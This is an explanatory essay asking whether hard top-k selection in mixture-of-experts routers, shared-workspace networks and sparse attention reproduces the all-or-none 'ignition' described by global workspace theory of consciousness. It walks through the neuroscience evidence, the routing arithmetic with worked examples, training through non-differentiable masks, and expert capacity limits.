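# Top-k routing and competition for workspace slots: do they reproduce ignition in a global workspace?

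## Global workspace theory, ignition and modular networks

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how information becomes conscious. In his account, the mind consists of many specialised processes, which run in parallel and largely in isolation, and one small shared store, the workspace. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action, when it enters the workspace and the workspace broadcasts it to the specialised processes. Neuroscientists later proposed that information enters the workspace through ignition, in which brain activity carrying one content suddenly amplifies itself, persists for a while and suppresses competing activity.

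Some artificial neural networks make a selection that somewhat resembles ignition. They choose among modules, which are parts of the network with their own parameters or state. In a mixture of experts, a small learned function scores the modules for each piece of text and passes the text only to the best few. In a shared-workspace network, modules compete to write to a few common memory slots, which all of them then read. Both designs can use hard top-k selection, which keeps the k highest-scoring candidates and gives every other candidate a weight of exactly zero. As in ignition, a few candidates win and the rest drop out. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on what ignition is and on what happens to the winners after selection.

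### Baars's theory in four parts

The first part of the theory is a set of specialised processes. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives three examples: one process turns sound into words, another turns the intention to type into finger movements, and a third retrieves the names of ancient Chinese philosophers without also retrieving German ones. Such processes can do a good deal without consciousness. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes experiments in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number appeared, the experimenters flashed another one, masked so that nobody consciously saw it. The closer the hidden number was to the visible one, the faster people answered, and brain recordings showed that the hidden number had already triggered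 activity in the motor cortex.

Second, contents compete to enter the workspace. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, a person is aware of one and then the other, rather than a blend. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, call this stage uptake. They point out that in Baars's version, a content needs not only a strong signal but also positive feedback from the modules it reaches, a requirement that summaries tend to omit. Without that feedback, the content fades, as the hum of a refrigerator fades from awareness once it carries no new information.

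The competition matters because of the third part, limited capacity. The specialised processes run in parallel and can together handle enormous amounts of information, while the workspace handles very little. Only a single coalition of processors sends its outputs there at any moment, as Dehaene (2026) summarised Baars in a lecture at the Collège de France. One effect of this limit is the attentional blink, in which a viewer who attends to the first of two items flashed in quick succession often fails to see the second. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't regard the small capacity as essential. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and they see no reason why that person should stop being conscious.

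The last part is broadcast, in which the workspace makes its content available to all modules. Each module can use the content but doesn't have to. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, point out that people do not put every thought into words or act on every plan, although the systems for speech and movement have access to both. Broadcast also explains why psychologists rely so heavily on verbal reports. The speech system is one of the modules that receive the content, so a person can usually report whatever has entered the workspace.

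### Ignition in the brain

Baars's theory is mainly psychological, though he suggested locating the workspace in the brain's diffuse reticular-thalamic activating system, which helps to control wakefulness. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) points out that this proposal does not separate how conscious a person is from what the person is conscious of. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache proposed a more definite network, the global neuronal workspace. It consists of neurons with long axons that connect distant areas of the cortex in both directions. These neurons are spread over much of the cortex but are densest in its frontal and parietal regions. A content becomes conscious only if this network amplifies activity in the area that represents it and holds that activity long enough for other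 processes to use it. Mashour and colleagues define ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition silences the rest.

*Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) uses a simulation to show how ignition could arise. The model has four levels of cortical areas, with two rival contents at each level and connections running both up and down. A stimulus sends a wave of firing up through the levels. If the stimulus is very short, the wave simply passes. Beyond a critical duration, the higher areas become active enough to excite the lower ones in return, which sustains the activity. The whole assembly then fires together for 200 to 300 milliseconds, until its neurons tire, and the neurons for the rival content fall silent. For brief stimuli, the length of this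 firing does not depend on how long the stimulus lasted. When Dehaene and Changeux disabled the downward connections, the first wave still occurred but ignition did not.

They also ran the model a hundred times with the same 15-millisecond stimulus, chosen to lie close to the threshold. The later burst of firing was sometimes intense and sometimes absent, with little in between. Small fluctuations in the network's ongoing activity determined which occurred. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, obtained similar all-or-none activity from a model of macaque cortex. A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions sends a system into a different kind of state.

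Do real brains split in this way? Average activity cannot settle the matter, since a steep but smooth response gives much the same average curve as a jump between two states. The spread across trials is more telling. Suppose that a fraction p of trials ends in a high state, the rest in a low state, and that the two lie a distance d apart. The mixture then adds

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. This term vanishes when every trial ends in the same state and is largest when p is one half, so a system with two states should be most variable right at the threshold.

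Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues looked for this peak in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021). Twenty people listened to vowels in noise while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. For roughly the first 250 milliseconds after a vowel, the variability of this activity stayed flat or rose steadily with the strength of the sound. After that, it peaked for vowels at the threshold of hearing, and a comparison of models favoured two states over one smoothly rising response for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. The listeners also rated audibility on a continuous scale, and their ratings of threshold sounds clustered near zero and above 50 per cent.

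The need to answer "heard" or "not heard" might itself force the split, so Sergent and colleagues played the same sounds to the same people while they did unrelated tasks. The P300, a brain wave that researchers had often taken as a mark of consciousness, disappeared, but the peak in variability remained. The brain's state after a sound also helped to predict whether a listener, asked at random what was on their mind, would mention the sound. These results are good evidence for two states but weaker evidence about the cause, because scalp recordings do not reveal whether loops between brain areas produce the jump.

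Recordings from individual brain areas give more direct evidence about the cause. In a 2018 experiment described by Mashour and colleagues, van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to report faint spots of light and recorded from two visual areas and the frontal cortex. Both seen and missed spots produced activity in the visual areas, but only seen spots set off strong, sustained firing in the frontal cortex. That firing also appeared on false alarms, when a monkey reported a spot that was not there.

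Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) found evidence against one prediction of the neuronal theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which tested predictions that the theory's proponents had agreed to in advance. The 256 participants viewed clearly visible images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The theory predicted a brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished, since both events change what the workspace holds. The second ignition was generally absent. This does not contradict the split at the threshold, but it counts against the stronger claim that ignition marks every update of conscious content.

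### Tokens, layers, softmax, attention and the residual stream

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models, or related designs. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "The river flooded the bank" might become five tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation.

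These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer performs the same general kind of computation with its own learned parameters, and its output goes to the next layer. In a model with forty layers, the vector that starts out as "bank" is revised forty times. The model then uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token.

Within a layer, the network often has to turn raw scores into shares, and for this it uses the softmax function. Given scores s₁ to sₙ, candidate i receives the weight

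exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, and no candidate gets exactly zero, however low its score. This makes softmax the standard form of soft selection. Hard top-k selection with k = 1 would keep only the first candidate.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each position produces a query, which roughly describes the information it needs, and a key, which describes the information it contains. For the token "bank", the network compares its query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matching scores into weights with softmax, and mixes in information from each token according to its weight. If "river" gets a weight of 0.6, the new vector for "bank" shifts strongly towards the riverside meaning and away from the financial one. VanRullen and Kanai warn that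 neuroscientists use the word "attention" differently, for a process that determines what a person consciously perceives and what is discarded. In a transformer, every position produces its query at the same time, and a good match for one position doesn't reduce the information available to another.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector. If the stream at "bank" holds (0.2, 1.0) and a layer produces (0.5, −0.3), the next layer receives (0.7, 0.7). Real streams have thousands of numbers instead of two. Later layers at that position can read what an earlier layer wrote, unless something written in between cancels it.

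### Where "bank" goes

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router, which is a learned function that scores the experts for each token. In a layer with 64 experts that uses one per token, the router might score all 64 for the token "bank" and send it only to expert 7. In a global workspace, the content "bank" goes to every module, so speech can name the riverbank, memory can retrieve last year's flood, and the motor system can plan a route around the mud.

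In an expert layer, processors compete to work on a token, whereas in a global workspace, contents compete to be made available to all the processors. Shared-workspace networks are closer to the theory in this respect, because their modules compete over what goes into the common slots. Mashour and colleagues describe the neuronal workspace itself as a distributed "router", meaning a network that amplifies information and makes it available to many areas. An expert layer's router does nearly the opposite, since it sends each token only to selected experts. An expert's output does return to the residual stream, but whether that amounts to broadcast is a separate question from how the router chose the expert.

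### Two readings of ignition

Ignition can be read as a functional requirement, so that a system has a global workspace only if contents enter it suddenly, by amplifying themselves past a threshold, and then stay. It can also be read as the brain's way of meeting a more general requirement, to select among contents when there is room for only a few. On the second reading, a machine could meet the same requirement by other means.

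Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the second reading. Drawing on Baars's work, they identify four uses of a workspace: it sorts important information from unimportant, keeps the picture of the world coherent, coordinates the modules, and catches errors. Each use requires some way of selecting information, but they argue that none plausibly requires the particular nonlinear activation that neurons show. They also quote the four conditions for a workspace that Butlin and colleagues drew up in 2023, which fit this reading because they don't include ignition. The conditions are specialised modules, a limited workspace with selective attention, global broadcast, and attention that depends on the system's current state.

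In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the founders of the neuronal theory, comment on a study by the AI company Anthropic that found something like a workspace inside its language model Claude. They regard special cell types as "largely irrelevant" to whether a machine can process information consciously. Yet they begin their list of differences between Claude and the brain with ignition, which they say "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose the test that Sergent and colleagues gave to people, which presents stimuli of graded strength and looks for a threshold and for responses that fall into two groups. However, they report a later analysis in which ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous in the early layers and gave way to a single interpretation in later ones.

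The two statements are compatible if ignition is a pattern of behaviour over time that neurons produce in one way and other hardware might produce in another. The pattern would then require a threshold and an exclusive winner, but not long axons. Whether the pattern itself is necessary is still disputed. Schwitzgebel notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett held a rival view, "fame in the brain", on which a content can be more or less widely available and no sharp line separates what is in the workspace from what is outside it. Schwitzgebel adds that all-or-nothing entry is the dominant version of the theory, but the issue remains unsettled.

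If ignition is a requirement, top-k selection has to reproduce the course of events in the brain, including the self-amplification and persistence, and a cut-off that only leaves a few winners may fall well short. On the more permissive reading, the selection only has to serve the same function as ignition, which is to determine which content gets the limited space and hold it there long enough for the other modules to use it. Even on this reading, the content still has to reach those modules.

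## What a hard top-k choice computes

A hard top-k choice begins with one score for each candidate. In a mixture of experts the candidates are the experts, and the router obtains their scores by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix of learned numbers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write out the remaining steps for Qwen3, a family of open language models. The layer forms a mask, which holds a 1 for each of the k highest scores and a 0 for every other score. It then applies softmax to the kept scores alone, so that candidate i receives the weight

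gᵢ = mᵢ exp(sᵢ) / (m₁ exp(s₁) + … + mₙ exp(sₙ)),

where sᵢ is its score and mᵢ its entry in the mask. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose four candidates, A, B, C and D, have scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0. Ordinary softmax gives them weights of about 0.46, 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02. Top-1 keeps only A, with a weight of 1. Top-2 keeps A and B and divides their exponentials, 7.39 and 6.69, by the sum of the two, which gives weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. C and D get exactly zero. The network doesn't have to run an expert whose weight is zero, and this saving in computation is the main reason engineers use the rule.

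Papers describe the steps of this operation in different orders. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, replace every score outside the top k with minus infinity and then apply softmax. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) applies softmax to all the scores and then divides each kept weight by the sum of the kept weights. The results are identical, since 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.42) is again 0.52. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, call the top-k softmax a hybrid of hard and soft selection. This is accurate for k above one, because everything outside the top k is excluded and the rest contributes to the output in proportion to graded weights. With k = 1, the selection is entirely hard, because the single kept score always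 gets a weight of 1.

### A choice by rank

Suppose B's score rises from 1.9 to 2.01. Under softmax, its weight rises from 0.42 to 0.44. Under top-1, its weight jumps from 0 to 1, and A's falls to 0. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives a condition that rules out such swaps. The set of winners cannot change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest winner and the highest loser. For top-1 that gap is 0.1, so movements below 0.05 cannot change the winner. For top-2 the gap is 1.4, between B and C, so the scores can move by almost 0.7 without changing the winners.

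How much a swap matters depends on the weight of the experts involved. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) points out that the selection always jumps at such a tie, but the layer's output can remain continuous if the experts that trade places have vanishing weight. A swap under top-1 replaces the entire output, whereas under top-2 with scores of 2.0, −1.0 and −1.01, the second expert has less than 5 per cent of the weight, so replacing it with the third changes little.

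Near-ties are common enough that rounding errors can change which experts the router picks. Computers round numbers, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree in the last digit. Ma and colleagues had a Qwen3 model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through their separate training software. The model's parameters were the same in both programs, but about 10 per cent of the router choices differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

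Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, traced how such differences start and spread. Xin repeatedly trained small language models from the same starting point on the same data, changing only details such as how the machines divided the work. Early in training, the choices that differed between runs were almost exactly the near-ties. At step 16, their median gap was 380 to 700 times smaller than that of the unchanged choices. Each flip changed training slightly, and by the end more than 90 per cent of routing choices differed between runs, although the models were equally good. Their predictions had drifted about 80 per cent as far apart as those of models with different random starting points, compared with 12 per cent for a comparable model without experts. Finer division into experts made near-ties more common. When Xin counted gaps below 1 per cent of the spread of a token's scores, near-ties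 rose from 2.7 per cent of choices with 8 experts to 23 per cent with 64, with a quarter of the experts chosen in each case.

Dividing the four original scores by 100 gives 0.020, 0.019, 0.005 and −0.010. Softmax now spreads its weight almost evenly, at about 0.25 each, but top-1 still picks A and gives it a weight of 1. Top-2 still picks A and B, although their weights depend on the sizes of the scores and move from 0.52 and 0.48 to almost exactly one half each. The set of winners depends only on the order of the scores, so a score doesn't have to reach any particular level to win.

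Exactly k candidates therefore win, however weak they all are. If every score were 10 lower, A would still win with −8.0. If B, C and D had scored −3, −4 and −5, top-2 would still have admitted B, at a weight below 0.01. C would have received no weight even if it had scored 1.89, narrowly missing the cutoff. Fluctuations in the scores can change only which candidates win a top-k choice, whereas in the brain simulation by Dehaene and Changeux, small fluctuations near the threshold determined whether a stimulus ignited at all.

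It is hard to call a score "weak", though, because adding the same constant to every score changes neither the softmax weights nor the top-k set. Training therefore need not give zero, or any other value, a special meaning. A standard router's scores compare experts with one another, and may contain no information about whether a token should get an expert at all.

The operation also keeps no record of earlier choices. If A's score dips to 1.85 for one step and then recovers, top-1 switches to B and then back to A. The surrounding network may well have a memory, because a winner's output can change the residual stream and therefore the scores in the next layer. Any persistence or recurrent amplification then comes from those connections rather than from the choice itself.

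### Thresholds, variable numbers and empty options

Other selection rules lack one or more of these properties. The table shows the results of applying five of these rules to the same candidates with the original scores, with all scores divided by 100, and with all scores lowered by 10.

| Rule | Original scores | Divided by 100 | Lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | all four: 0.46, 0.42, 0.10, 0.02 | all four: about 0.25 each | all four: 0.46, 0.42, 0.10, 0.02 |
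| Top-2 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Fixed threshold at 1.0 | A and B | none | none |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | A and B | all four | A and B |
| Top-1 with an empty option at 1.0 | A | none | none |

Softmax avoids sudden swaps, but the network has to run every expert, which takes a lot of computation when there are many, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes.

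*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares fixed top-k with top-p, which adds experts from the highest weight down until their total weight passes p. Top-p therefore selects more experts when the weights are more even. When the scores shrink by a factor of 100, it admits more candidates, whereas a fixed threshold admits fewer. Top-p always selects at least one candidate, so it can admit more when the scores are close, but it can't reject every candidate when all the scores are low.

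A threshold can select any number of items, from none to all. *ERMoE* (2025) combines a threshold of 0.5 with a cap of k experts in an image classifier. A cap of one lowered accuracy because many tokens that met the threshold benefited from another expert. A loose cap also lowered accuracy because it let in experts that barely passed the threshold and diluted the mixture.

In practice the threshold may move. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert its own threshold, which follows a running estimate based on the scores of many tokens. An expert processes any token that exceeds its threshold, regardless of how the other experts scored. In experiments with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, this method needed 1.6 times fewer training tokens than a fixed-k model to reach the same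 performance. However, if every score in the model gradually shrank a hundredfold, the thresholds would shrink with them. The rule therefore still depends on a comparison, because it tests whether a token scores unusually high for that expert relative to other tokens, rather than relative to other experts.

The network can also learn how many candidates to admit. In *LD-MoLE* (2025), a small extra network predicts how sparse the selection should be for each token. *ProbMoE* (2026) replaces the fixed choice with a probabilistic one. In a measurement on 656,000 tokens, the version that varies the number of experts gave more to rare tokens and fewer to common ones, so the number of winners rose with something like difficulty.

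An empty option is a dummy candidate that has a score but contributes nothing. With a score of 1.0, it loses to A in the original example but wins once the scores shrink, and the layer then selects no real candidate. This adds a threshold to the competition by rank. A top-k rule needs k empty options before it can exclude every real candidate. Under top-2 with the shrunken scores, for example, a single empty option takes one place and A takes the other. With k empty options, the rule selects the highest-scoring candidates above the threshold, up to k of them.

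*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models whose attention layers use a soft variant of the empty option, called an "attention sink". The sink is a learned number whose exponential is added to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights of the real candidates no longer have to add up to one. In the running example, a sink with a score of 3.0 would reduce their total to 0.44. These models still have a selection step that fills all k places first, but the sink allows attention to give the selected entries almost no weight.

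### Training through a choice without a slope

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of the error, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The mask provides no useful gradient for this procedure. A small change in a score usually doesn't change the mask, so the derivative is zero, and at a tie the mask jumps, so no derivative exists.

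Gradients can still pass through the weights of the kept candidates. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes when expert i's output gets more weight, and let ā be the average of these rates over the winners, weighted by g. The derivative of the loss with respect to a winner's score is then

gᵢ (aᵢ − ā).

If more of A would raise the loss at a rate of 1, and more of B would lower it at a rate of 1, the gradients on their scores are about 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Training therefore lowers A's score and raises B's. After enough steps, A's score may fall below C's, and C then enters the selection as a by-product of adjustments to the weights of the items already selected.

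Shazeer and colleagues trained their router this way and noted that it requires k to be greater than one. In the formula, a single winner is its own average, so the derivative is zero and the router learns nothing from the task. A top-1 layer can avoid this by multiplying the winner's output by its original softmax weight (0.46 in the example), which depends on the scores.

Neither method tests whether a losing expert would have done better. C and D produce no output for this token, so their parameters receive no gradient. If the weights are computed over the winners alone, the scores of C and D receive none either. An expert that seldom wins therefore learns slowly. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tended to settle on the same few experts, which then trained faster and won even more often. Engineers counteract this with load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens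 across experts. Even without load balancing, a neglected expert may still be selected later, because changes elsewhere in the network can alter the token's vector or lower the winners' scores.

*DSelect-k* (2021) demonstrates the difficulty on artificial data generated by a known mixture of experts, so the correct selection was known. Plain top-k kept oscillating between experts and did not recover the correct ones, but a smooth substitute that still ends up with k experts did. However, the substitute runs all the experts at the start of training, so it saves no computation during that period.

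Adding noise is a remedy that takes less computation. Shazeer and colleagues add a random number to each score before the cut and let the network learn how large the noise should be. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for each candidate, C outscores A in about 14 per cent of draws, despite being 1.5 points behind. Losing candidates are therefore selected occasionally, and their scores can rise if they do well. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The method samples experts while the model writes, records them, and activates the same experts during the update so that they receive the gradient.

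A straight-through estimator uses the hard mask to compute the output, but substitutes the slope of a soft function, such as softmax, when it computes the gradient. Under top-1, the network would pass on only A's output, while the gradient would be computed as if the weights were 0.46, 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02, so even D's score could change. Learning is biased because this is the gradient of a function that the network did not compute. The gradient also depends on what B, C and D would have contributed. Finding this out takes little computation when the candidates are vectors already in memory, but in an expert layer it would require running every expert.

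Shazeer and colleagues described the jumps in the router's output as "theoretically scary discontinuities", but had not seen them cause problems in practice. They have since caused problems in reinforcement learning, which often uses one program to generate answers and another to update the model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives a simple example in which the first program selects experts 2 and 7 for a token and the second selects 2 and 8. Expert 8 then receives a gradient for text it did not help produce. Ma and colleagues found that such mismatches can make training collapse. To prevent this, they store the mask from the first program and reuse it in the second, but still compute the weights from the current scores so that the router can learn. This halved the measured discrepancy between the two programs' predictions and brought it close to that of a model without experts.

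### The same choice inside attention

Some recent language models also apply top-k selection to earlier tokens. In standard attention, the number of comparisons between tokens grows as L² for a text of L tokens, which becomes very expensive for long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced, inserts a selection step. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

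I(t, s) = w₁ max(0, q₁ · kₛ) + … + w_H max(0, q_H · kₛ).

The H small queries q and their weights w come from the current token, and the small key kₛ comes from the earlier one. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores, roughly one in 63 in a text of 128,000 tokens, and applies ordinary attention only to those. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

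In the Qwen3 expert layer, the same scores determine which experts are selected and how they are weighted. Here the indexer only selects the tokens, and attention then computes their weights from its own queries and keys. The indexer's top-ranked token can therefore still receive hardly any weight. The indexer also selects tokens separately for each position, so a token left out for one query may be selected for the next.

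DeepSeek trained this choice without sending any gradient from the language task through it. During a warm-up of 1,000 steps, the model used full attention and only the indexer trained, learning to match the distribution of attention over all earlier tokens. The whole model then trained with selection for another 15,000 steps. The indexer still learned to match the attention weights, but only over the tokens it had selected, so a useful token that it left out could not contribute to its loss, much as an unused expert gets no chance to improve. The warm-up presumably matters because it is the only phase in which the indexer learns from every candidate. It does not seem essential, however, because a later DeepSeek model trained with sparse attention from the start.

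The models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai also use this method, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was sensitive to the exact set of winners. Some fast implementations of the top-k operation are non-deterministic, so they can return different results for the same input. With these, performance dropped drastically after only a few steps. A slower but deterministic implementation solved the problem, and the developers also froze the indexer's parameters during reinforcement learning. Storing and replaying the selections, as Ma and colleagues do for experts, was impractical with 2,048 winners per token.

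The DeepSeek-V4 models select among compressed entries, each made from four tokens, rather than among single tokens. The smaller model selects 512 entries and the larger one 1,024. For a text of a million tokens, the smaller model keeps about 0.2 per cent of the entries. Attention can always reach the most recent 128 tokens without this selection.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which some layers select their own 512 entries, while others reuse the most recent selection from an earlier layer. *Multi-layer Indexer* notes that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, so repeating the search in each layer wastes work. In the second half of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a layer that makes a fresh selection searches only a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions, chosen by an earlier layer. An entry outside that pool cannot be selected there, however well it matches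 the later layer's query. Early success therefore carries over from layer to layer in this model, but the designers fixed in advance which layers reuse a selection, and how strongly the selected entries match does not affect how long the selection lasts.

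## How mixture-of-experts models route tokens

In an ordinary transformer layer, a feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this single network with multiple experts.

Take a layer with eight experts and k = 2, and let the token "bank" reach it as the vector u = (0.2, 1.0). The router's matrix holds one row for each expert. Expert 7's row is (1, 2), so it scores 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0 = 2.2. Expert 3's row is (−1, 2), so it scores 1.8. Suppose the scores of experts 1 to 8 are 0.3, −0.5, 1.8, 0.9, −1.1, 0.2, 2.2 and 1.0. Experts 7 and 3 win, and the top-k softmax gives them weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. Both process the same vector u, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to it:

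h = u + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u).

Here Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for six of the eight experts. If expert 7 produces (0.5, −0.5) and expert 3 produces (1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is (0.7, −0.1), and the residual stream at "bank" changes from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.9). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirmed on two Granite models that this sum enters the residual stream exactly as the output of a single feed-forward network would. The next layer receives (0.9, 0.9) with no record of which experts contributed.

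The software never sends the vector to the other six experts, and *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that neither their outputs nor their scores affect the result.

Some models calculate the weights differently. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which each winner's weight is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is its score. Experts 7 and 3 would get weights of 0.90 and 0.86, which don't have to add up to one. If every score were 10 lower, the same two experts would still win, but their weights would fall below 0.001 and the layer would add almost nothing. The size of the scores can therefore affect the layer's output, even though the selection depends only on their order.

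### From a few networks to 896 experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. In their test, they trained several small networks to tell vowels apart, together with a gating network that assigned each of them a weight for every input. The training rule made the small networks compete, so each came to handle a different part of the task. However, every network processed every input during training, so this specialization saved no computation.

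Shazeer and colleagues reduced the computation in 2017 by introducing a hard cut-off, which let them put thousands of experts into a language model and run only a few per token. Google researchers then moved the mixture-of-experts layer into the transformer. Their GShard model used two experts per token, and the Switch Transformer, presented by William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer in 2021, used one. The Switch Transformer multiplied the chosen expert's output by its original softmax weight so that the router could still learn.

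*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the current design to two changes by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek split each large expert into several small ones, so that the router could combine them more flexibly. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 allows 28 combinations, whereas choosing 8 out of 256 allows about 410 trillion. DeepSeek also added shared experts, which process every token and don't compete for selection. They are meant to learn what is useful for all tokens, so that the routed experts don't each have to.

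The largest model below is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. The number of shared experts comes from its model card. Moonshot AI describes the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the same model with further training. The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek-V4*, those for A.X K2 from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and those for Qwen3 from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

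| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Share chosen | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none |

Shared experts are optional. Qwen3's developers removed them and relied on balanced training to let widely useful abilities form among the routed experts.

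Kimi K3 uses a version of a design called LatentMoE. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that in this design the router scores the full token vector, but the routed experts work on a compressed copy. In Kimi K3, the full vector has 7,168 numbers and the copy has 3,584.

The first three expert layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models route tokens with a hash function, a fixed formula that assigns each token in the vocabulary to certain experts without competition. In these layers, "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. This method works in a leading model, which suggests that an expert layer's main benefit, more parameters for the same computation, does not depend on competition among experts.

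### Competition for a token and competition for an expert

So far the experts have competed for the token. In many systems the tokens also compete for the experts, because each expert has a limited number of places. Engineers spread the experts over many chips and reserve a fixed amount of room on each. *Turn Waste into Worth* (2024) calls this limit the capacity. For T tokens and n experts it is

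capacity = c × T / n,

where c is the capacity factor, which engineers typically set to k. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts and c = 2, each expert has 250 places. That would be exactly enough if the tokens divided themselves evenly. If 300 tokens choose expert 7, however, 50 of them lose their place there, while 50 places elsewhere stay empty and the software fills them with padding. Raising c to 2.4 would give every expert 300 places and save those 50 tokens, but 400 of the 2,400 places would then be empty.

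In the systems that *Turn Waste into Worth* describes, a full expert rejects the tokens with the lowest scores. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) notes that which tokens are rejected depends on the details of the software, so they are not always the ones with the lowest scores. A rejected token still goes to its other chosen expert if that one has room. If both are full, the token skips the routed experts and passes through the residual stream unchanged. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 experts, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) found that up to about 25 per cent of tokens got no expert.

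A rejected token can be sent to another expert with free places, but *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), which deals with trillion-parameter training, argues that this can do harm because the extra tokens pull the expert away from its specialisation, even if they match it fairly well. Other systems have no capacity limit, so only the competition among experts remains. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compared systems with and without a limit in preliminary experiments with 256, 512 and 1,024 experts and found that they performed about equally well. The limit is therefore an engineering convenience, and an expert layer can work without it.

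In expert-choice routing, each expert selects its highest-scoring tokens, instead of each token selecting its experts. Suppose expert 7 has room for two tokens, and the five tokens of "The river flooded the bank" score 0.1, 2.6, 1.1, 0.2 and 2.2. The expert selects "river" and "bank". Every expert fills its quota exactly, but the number of experts per token varies, so "river" might go to all eight experts and "the" to none.

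This rule causes a problem in a model that generates text from left to right. If the sentence continued with "near the estuary" and "estuary" scored 2.4, it would push "bank" out of its place. Training would then use information that the model lacks during generation, when the later word does not exist yet. *MoE World Tour*, a series of blog posts by Jianlin Su, adds that the choice also depends on which other texts the computer processes at the same time. Su proposes replacing the contest with a threshold for each expert, much like the moving thresholds of Sun and colleagues.

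Diffusion language models avoid the problem because they refine all positions of a text together. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the share of tokens that no routed expert processed in such a model. With a fixed quota, the share averaged 2.7 per cent across all layers. It was below 1.1 per cent in most middle layers but between 20 and 32 per cent in the first layer, depending on the version of the method. Shared experts still processed these tokens.

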